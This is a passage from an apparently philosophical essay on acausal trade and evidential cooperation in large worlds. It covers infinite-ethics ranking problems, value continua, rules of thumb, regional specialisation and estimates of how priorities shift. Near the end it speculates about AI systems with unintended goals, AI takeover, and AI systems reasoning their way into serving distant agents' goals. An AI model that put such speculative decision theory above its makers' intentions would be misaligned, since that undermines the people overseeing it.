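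The rule easily handles an act that affects a single region. It also handles the compromise function, which gains 4.1 in every region when everyone shares. But A's own goal loses 2.9 in each suffering reducer's region and gains 7.1 in each art lover's. If A adds one loss for every gain, the total rises by 4.1 each time, but if it adds three losses for every gain, the total falls by 1.7. Both orders include every region because there are infinitely many of each kind, so the rule can't rank the two worlds. A can tell that sharing is better for the compromise function, but not whether it is better for reducing suffering, which was its reason for joining.

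A cleverer rule won't help if it keeps to three principles:

- A change that is better for someone and worse for nobody is an improvement.
- Rearranging who gets what in the same way in both worlds doesn't affect which is better.
- If one world is at least as good as another, this remains true after averaging both with the same third world.

Goodman and Lederman prove that no rule satisfying all three conditions can rank two worlds that their rule leaves unranked, provided each world has only finitely many welfare levels. The alternating example has three levels: 0, 7.1 and 10.

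A simpler case shows the source of the problem. In the first world, one infinite group is well off. In the second, a separate infinite group is well off instead. Exchanging the groups turns each world into the other, so neither can be better. They can't be equally good either. If they were, making one member of the first group badly off would make the first world worse than the second. But the rest of the group would still be infinite, so the same exchange would show that neither world is worse. If A insists that location makes no difference, it therefore has to accept that it can't compare many infinite worlds.

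### Whether ordinary choices rescue the trade

Most writers on acausal trade set these problems aside. Armstrong assumes a finite number of rooms because he doesn't see how to rank infinitely many disconnected pieces of a world. Oesterheld's calculations also assume finite numbers, though he expects a solution to preserve most conclusions of finite ethics. Treutlein makes the same assumption and admits that it is a problem, but thinks a solution probably wouldn't change his conclusions. MacAskill and colleagues address the infinite case, but conclude only that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports their wager.

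*Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* replies that infinity is "everyone's problem". If infinitely many copies of you each gain \$1, standard arithmetic makes this no worse than each gaining \$10, which is absurd whether or not anyone trades. Any acceptable theory has to avoid this result, and the leading candidates do. The paper allows for exceptions, such as one of Bostrom's approaches, which evaluates acts by what they cause. Under that approach, A would count only the 2.9 it gives up in its own region.

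The reply fails for someone who considers only what she causes. Her ordinary choices affect finitely many people, so the rule about differences can rank those choices while leaving the trade unranked.

This problem is much more serious for an agent that accepts that its choices are linked to those of similar agents. Suppose A is considering a medicine that cures nine patients in ten and kills the tenth. If A prescribes it, so do infinitely many similar agents, and infinitely many patients recover while infinitely many die. So if A can't rank sharing against keeping, it can't rank prescribing the medicine against withholding it either.

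A could avoid this problem by comparing expected differences. It doesn't know which patients will die, and the medicine improves each patient's prospects. It also doesn't know which regions hold art lovers. If every other region is equally likely to hold either type, sharing adds an expected (7.07 − 2.93)/2 = 2.07 to A's goal in each one. The expected difference is negative only in A's own region, so the sum is positive in any order. Awkwardly, A prefers sharing even though it would no longer be able to rank the two worlds if it knew exactly who lived where.

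Extending expected value to an infinite universe can also give EDT too much influence. With 1,000 art lovers, the wager required a credence in EDT of just over 4 per cent. When MacAskill and colleagues apply expanding volumes to expected value, the stakes under EDT grow without limit while those under CDT stay fixed, so any credence above zero is enough. Bostrom and Ord both discuss this problem as fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of infinite value outweighs every finite consideration. Ord suspects the answer lies in limits on what morality can demand, not in how we value infinite outcomes. Tarsney and Wilkinson think acts with infinite predictable effects still pose substantial unresolved problems. Joe Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* names acausal influence as one of two ways to have such effects, and the one that requires less exotic science.

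### A continuum of value systems

Treutlein is more concerned about his model's assumption that the list of types is finite. Values can differ by degrees, so there may be a continuum of types. For example, one party may care slightly more about music than painting, and another slightly more than that. He thinks it may be possible to divide the continuum into a finite list and approximately recover his results, but he doesn't rule out entirely new problems. Our ability to make ordinary choices is no reassurance here, because a doctor choosing a medicine doesn't need a list of every value system in the universe.

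If values are spread smoothly over a continuum, any exact set of values has probability zero. The weighted sum becomes an integral, and changing the outcome for a single value system doesn't affect it. As with the pigment that only Bob could use, wasting a resource that is useful to only one exact value system doesn't lower the compromise utility, so maximizing that utility no longer guarantees full Pareto optimality.

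Whether a finite list is a good approximation also depends on the returns to resources. Suppose every region has 100 units, equally common value systems want entirely different things, and understanding them takes no resources. The table shows how many times as much each goal gets if every region splits its resources evenly among the goals, compared with every region serving only its own goal.

| Value systems on the list | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
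|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 15.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 21.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 21.7 |

Making the list longer eventually has almost no effect on the estimated gain under logarithmic returns, but under square-root returns the gain keeps growing, so no finite list gives the right answer for the continuum. This happens because square-root returns imply, unrealistically, that the first tiny amount of resources spent on a goal does an enormous amount of good.

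The approximation works better if similar parties want similar things. Art made for someone who slightly prefers music will also please someone whose preference is slightly stronger, so one entry on the list can stand for both. The values may not form a true continuum, since Knobe and colleagues argue that the number of possible histories is finite. But the list of values in those histories could still be far too long for any civilisation to devote even one atom to each. It would have to group them, and distant parties might group them differently.

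## Acting on the compromise

A civilisation that can only sort distant values into rough groups can't calculate the compromise utility function exactly, but Oesterheld doesn't think it needs to. People who have never studied game theory usually have a sense of what is fair, and he expects such intuitions to capture many of the gains from trade between regions.

### Rules of thumb

His mildest rule is to give up a resource that is only slightly useful to you if it is very valuable to some prominent value system, and not to hurt such value systems for a small gain. A more demanding rule is to make every decision in favor of the prominent value system with the most at stake.

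He would also have participants drop any cause on which they are evenly divided. He quotes Toby Ord, who points out that charities for and against gun control could each cancel some of their campaigning and give the money to a cause both support. On Earth, each side would want to see the other do its part, but between regions, a party's decision to drop its own campaign is its only evidence that its opponents elsewhere are dropping theirs.

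A value system that is hard to help should get extra attention when someone has a chance to help it, since otherwise its holders would have little reason to take part. CLR therefore warns against calling a project good for the compromise without comparing it with the alternatives. Suppose ten parties can each give 1 unit of utility to each of four common goals, and one of the ten could instead give 6 units to a rare fifth goal. With equal weights, that party adds 4 units to the compromise function by joining the others and 6 by helping the rare goal. If all ten choose the common project because it benefits most value systems, every party adds something to the compromise function, but the rare goal gets nothing.

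### Cooperation between people who reject the idea

Two groups on one planet may be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma and have no interest in distant regions. Oesterheld argues that someone who accepts acausal trade should still help them cooperate. He uses these payoffs, with group 1's first:

| | Group 2 cooperates | Group 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Group 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

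Suppose both groups' values are equally common across the multiverse, and nobody else cares how their conflict turns out. An outsider who maximises the compromise function then adds the two groups' payoffs. The total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. She therefore has reason to persuade either group to cooperate, even if she cares about neither group's goals for their own sake.

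If group 1 accepts acausal trade, it also maximises the total, and it does best by cooperating regardless of what group 2 does. However, if the groups meet repeatedly and group 1 always cooperates, group 2 can defect every time, which keeps the total at 3. Group 1 may therefore need to punish defection to some extent, though Oesterheld leaves the best strategy to further research.

Helping one side cooperate can backfire. If a lone cooperator lost 3 instead of getting 0, the two sides' combined payoff would be 0, which is worse than mutual defection. A third party may also have an interest in the conflict. Oesterheld imagines that the survivors of a nuclear war would develop values that some distant parties share, in which case peace between nuclear powers would hurt those parties. He doesn't find this plausible enough to act on, because it depends on too many assumptions.

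One can act on the compromise even if the people one helps reason differently. CLR doubts that Earth is large enough to contain many people whose decisions are closely linked to one's own. The reward for treating neighbours well would come from distant agents who do the same in their own regions. CLR also notes that someone who thinks the idea is mistaken could benefit by pretending to believe it, so participants who can meet still need ordinary reasons to trust each other.

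### Pluralism and moral reflection

The compromise function includes many goals, but people who think hard about ethics often settle on a single theory. Oesterheld, who is mainly a utilitarian, concludes that he should want people to hold a mixture of values. If relieving suffering and making art have equal weight, and the value of each grows with the square root of the resources spent on it, a planet that spends all of its 100 units on relieving suffering adds 10 to the compromise function. Moving 20 units to art raises this to 13.4, and moving another 30 raises it only to 14.1. Most of the benefit therefore comes from making extreme views a little less extreme.

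One could instead promote preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy everyone's preferences. Oesterheld gives this a low priority because it differs from the compromise. It counts the preferences of agents who don't take part in the trade, perhaps including small animals, which are so numerous that their preferences could dominate the total. Most of its supporters would also refuse to give a billionaire's preferences more weight than a beggar's, whereas bargaining usually gives more weight to agents with more power. They would also have no reason to teach anyone the decision theory behind the trade.

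The argument for promoting moral reflection is that more of the distant parties probably want people to act on considered values than on unconsidered ones. Oesterheld gives himself as an example. He doesn't know how much insect suffering should count, or how to deal with infinities in ethics, so he would benefit if people elsewhere worked on these questions. But moral discussion helps the compromise only if it moves people towards the values in the compromise function. It can also make opponents more extreme, and he leaves the question of its overall effect to empirical research.

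### When rival campaigns cancel out

If a suffering reducer campaigns to shift her planet's resources from art to relief, her choice is evidence that art lovers on other planets are campaigning for the opposite. Oesterheld calls this a tug-of-war and thinks participants should stay out of it. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, notes that the strength of this argument depends on whether her choice provides as much evidence about what art lovers do as about what other suffering reducers do.

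Suppose her campaign would move 5 units from art to relief, and each unit is worth 1 to either goal. She could instead work on a project that gives $g$ units to each goal. In a large world with equally many art lovers facing the mirror-image choice, she should prefer the shared project if

$$\ell_{\text{other}}(5+g) > \ell_{\text{own}}(5-g).$$

The left side is what she gains when art lovers stop campaigning against relief and join the project. The right side is what she loses when other suffering reducers stop campaigning for relief. If the two links are equal, any shared project that does some good is better than the campaign. If her link to art lovers is only a tenth of her link to suffering reducers, the project has to give each goal more than 4.1 units to be better than the campaign, which is nearly as much as the campaign would win for her goal.

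Finnveden's own guess has a lower end of one tenth for two groups who want to improve the far future, one by making it very good and the other by preventing terrible outcomes, above all suffering. He thinks members of each group should look for ways to help the other at little sacrifice to themselves, avoid seriously harming it, and give slightly more weight to their skills relative to their values when choosing their work.

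Finnveden doubts that this changes many decisions now. He doesn't think the competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, is mainly a dispute over what should happen throughout the universe.

Campaigning doesn't always cancel out. If a planet already spends 90 units on relief and 10 on art, even a suffering reducer who follows the compromise should campaign for art, because an even split would raise the compromise function from 12.6 to 14.1. Oesterheld says it may help if all participants pull the values of unusual civilisations towards the average. A campaign also keeps its effect if all its opponents reject superrationality, because the campaigner's choice is then no evidence about theirs.

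Oesterheld sees a stronger case for promoting concerns that distant parties share, for instance by persuading people to give less priority to their own nation. Distant parties would also benefit if donors focused more on results, because most charitable money goes to organisations that achieve much less than the best ones.

### Ideal and practical trade

CLR describes how an ideal reasoner would divide the work:

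1. List every participating value system and rank the projects that would help it most in every situation.
2. Change the projects wherever two or more value systems would do better with a joint plan.
3. Weight the value systems by how common and influential their holders are.
4. Predict what imperfect agents would do with those weights, and add up what each value system would gain.
5. Adjust the weights until all of them gain about equally.

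It tells humans not to attempt this and offers a practical version that starts from the value systems people on Earth hold. Participants find out which projects each value system favours, ideally by asking its supporters, and drop or alter projects that would hurt the others. They also look for projects that nobody would rank first but nearly everyone would welcome, and give extra weight to any value system that has lost a lot in the process. Each person then takes the project for which she has the greatest comparative advantage, meaning the one where she gives up least, relative to other participants, by not doing something else.

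If several projects seem equally suitable, she can pick one at random. CLR also suggests spending an hour each month thinking about how to help a randomly chosen value system, since the first hour of thought is likely to produce the ideas that take the fewest resources to carry out.

Working on widely shared aims can conflict with using one's comparative advantage. Shared aims are safer, because a person who works on them usually advances her own values even if the theory is wrong. But if everyone works only on shared aims, the value systems that are hardest to help lose out. CLR thinks comparative advantage can produce especially large gains, though it may require someone to do work that is useless or even harmful by her own values. She should therefore be more confident that the trade works before doing such work.

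"Superrationalizing", in which an agent misjudges the rule it is really following, is a danger here too. Suppose people with unusual values all join a popular project that does nothing for those values, trusting more careful agents elsewhere to look after rare goals. If even they don't search for ways to help rare goals, their behaviour is evidence that nobody does. The same problem affects random choices. Someone might resolve to study an obscure value system if a die lands on six five times in a row, a 1 in 7,776 chance. If she wouldn't follow through, she can't expect distant agents to keep such promises either.

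CLR hopes that honest mistakes will favour a given value system as often as they hurt it. That seems optimistic, because CLR also expects people to drift towards high-status projects, and such errors would all favour the same values. Even unbiased mistakes waste resources, and CLR admits that it isn't obvious whether its procedure would still produce gains after accounting for all possible errors.

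### Regions that specialise

Comparative advantage could apply to regions as well as people. Suppose A's region can turn each unit of resources into 1 unit of relief from suffering or 3 units of art, and B's region can turn each unit into 3 units of relief or 1 unit of art. Each region has 100 units of resources, and neither goal has diminishing returns.

| | Total relief | Total art |
|---|---|---|
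| Each region serves its own party's goal | 100 | 100 |
| Each region splits its resources evenly | 200 | 200 |
| Each region makes what it is better at | 300 | 300 |

Although A still cares only about suffering, it does best if its region makes only art. Some advocates of acausal trade conclude that each universe will mostly contain whatever it is comparatively good at producing, regardless of who lives there. They expect the gains to be enormous, because other universes may have different physics and be far better suited than ours to some goals.

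This result depends on the regions mirroring each other. Suppose instead that A's region can make 2 units of relief or 6 of art from each unit of resources, while B's can make 1 of either. Without trade, there are 200 units of relief and 100 of art. If both regions specialise completely, there are 100 of relief and 600 of art, so A gets half as much relief as it had without trade. If A's region puts only 40 units of resources into art while B's makes only relief, the totals are 220 of relief and 240 of art, which is better for both than not trading.

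No set of weights reliably selects that last outcome. If a unit of relief counts three times as much as a unit of art, A's region scores the same however it divides its resources. If relief counts for slightly less, A's region should make only art, and if it counts for slightly more, only relief. In a market, B would have to offer A enough to make the exchange worthwhile. Maximising a weighted sum doesn't guarantee that A benefits, and supporters of specialisation concede that the comparison with a market isn't quite right.

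Critics also object that trade requires a future in which each side's reward depends on what it did, which is essentially the causal decision theorist's objection again. Another objection is that societies that give up much of what they value locally will tend to be rare, because others will outcompete them. If so, A has fewer partners and smaller gains, but this doesn't show that the societies that do take part would have done better by refusing.

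It is hard in practice to know what one's region is good at compared with places nobody can observe. Supporters of specialisation assume that an advanced civilisation could simulate many other universes to find out. Humans can't, and CLR calls comparisons with unknown parts of the multiverse incredibly intractable. It recommends that people compare themselves with others on Earth instead.

### How far priorities would shift

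Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, estimates how much more we should value help for distant civilisations if we accept ECL. Let $f$ be the average overlap between our values and theirs. Without ECL, a benefit to a randomly chosen civilisation is worth $f$ times as much to us as the same benefit to our own values. If we count what our choice indicates about other civilisations, this becomes approximately

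$$f + (1-f)\frac{\ell_{\text{other}}}{\ell_{\text{own}}}.$$

Finnveden guesses that the overlap is about 18 per cent and that our link to civilisations with different values is a third of our link to those that share ours. With these numbers, the value of helping a random civilisation rises from 18 to 45 per cent of the value of helping ourselves, a factor of 2.5. He calls the numbers terrible, and suspects that after more thought he would settle on a factor between 1.5 and 10.

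The result depends heavily on the links, which DiGiovanni expects to be much more unequal. If our link to civilisations with different values were a fiftieth as strong as our link to those that share our values, the value would rise by just 9 per cent.

Finnveden applies the estimate to AI systems that end up with goals their makers didn't intend. It might be possible to make such systems less spiteful, or more willing to compromise with other civilisations. If ECL is right, this work is more valuable.

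Finnveden expects other changes to be smaller. If humans died out, alien civilisations might eventually settle some of the space we would have used, so someone who also cares about alien values should worry slightly less about human extinction from causes other than AI. He estimates that aliens would never reach about a third of the space we could reach first, and that there is a one in three chance that intelligent life wouldn't evolve on Earth again. On those numbers, about a tenth of the space would stay empty. Even someone who valued alien goals as much as human ones would still have a tenth of her original reason to prevent extinction. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL gave alien values more than half the weight of our own, so at least half of the reason should remain.

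ECL might also favour preventing suffering over creating an ideal future. Suppose ten times as many agents share our idea of suffering as share our idea of a good life, but our average link to them is half as strong. Work to reduce suffering would then become five times as valuable. Oesterheld similarly observes that value systems differ on which future is best, but war and early death are bad according to nearly all of them.

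The values of distant AI systems are the most speculative case. If our choices were evidence about theirs, we would have some reason to serve their goals, even if their makers never intended those goals. Finnveden thinks our choices are probably weaker evidence about AI systems' choices than about those of evolved aliens, because AI systems would have minds less similar to ours and face less similar decisions. He doesn't think this consideration would reduce the value of preventing an AI takeover by more than half. It might be good to give AI systems backup goals that distant systems would approve of, but he finds it very hard to tell which changes would help.

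### Shared norms in place of tailored deals

According to an alternative view called acausal normalcy, civilisations should look for norms that nearly all of them could accept, rather than trades with particular partners. Its supporters think this is easier, because a civilisation can work out by reasoning which norms others would endorse, without simulating them. They regard moral philosophy as a rough human attempt at the same task.

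Their main candidates are norms about boundaries, such as skin, the walls of a home or a national border. A norm against crossing such a boundary without consent is simple to state and, unlike a norm about fashion, doesn't depend on local tastes. On a cosmic scale, it might mean that no civilisation should fill another's surroundings with copies of itself. It is a conjecture that distant civilisations would accept such norms, and even its supporters don't expect AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

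Both approaches try to benefit many parties at once and recommend fairly ordinary decency, but they differ in how much they could achieve. In the earlier example where B can create suffering to pressure A, a norm against doing so would protect A from its worst outcome. But in the opening example, A and B each get 10 if they only refrain from harming each other, compared with 14.1 if they share. To get the rest of the gains, each needs to know something about what the other wants.

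### Leaving the trade to later agents

Finnveden would leave most decisions about the trade to future generations. They will know more about which value systems exist, and they will decide how to use resources beyond Earth. Since A and B never observe each other, later help is usually worth as much to them as help now.

The difference in scale also favours waiting. Suppose people today control a thousandth of the resources their successors will, and the gains from trade are proportional to the resources used. A 1 percentage point increase in the chance that their successors trade is then worth ten times as much as trading perfectly today.

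People who defer can still do something useful now. Oesterheld suggests that a small group should spread the idea before trying to help distant parties directly, since someone who persuades two others has doubled what she could have done alone. He also thinks work on how AI systems make decisions could be among the most effective options. People could try to program the compromise into a system directly, but if the theory is wrong, the system would use resources on alien goals without getting anything in return. A system that reasons well about decisions could work out the compromise for itself, and stop if it concluded there was nobody to trade with.

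The goals people give the system would still matter, because they help determine the compromise. If 1,000 equally powerful civilisations each build such a system, each civilisation contributes a thousandth of the function that all 1,000 systems maximise. This gives each civilisation as much total influence as full control of one system would.

Some mistakes need to be prevented now rather than left to wiser successors. Finnveden worries that people or early AI systems might rush into bad commitments, or learn things that weaken the evidence their choices provide. The second worry complicates the case for deferring, because the knowledge that makes later agents better at the trade could also weaken their reason to take part. Oesterheld's warning about harmful information applies even to research into who benefits from the compromise. CLR isn't convinced that the theory should have much influence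 on what people do, and ECL is not among its current research priorities.
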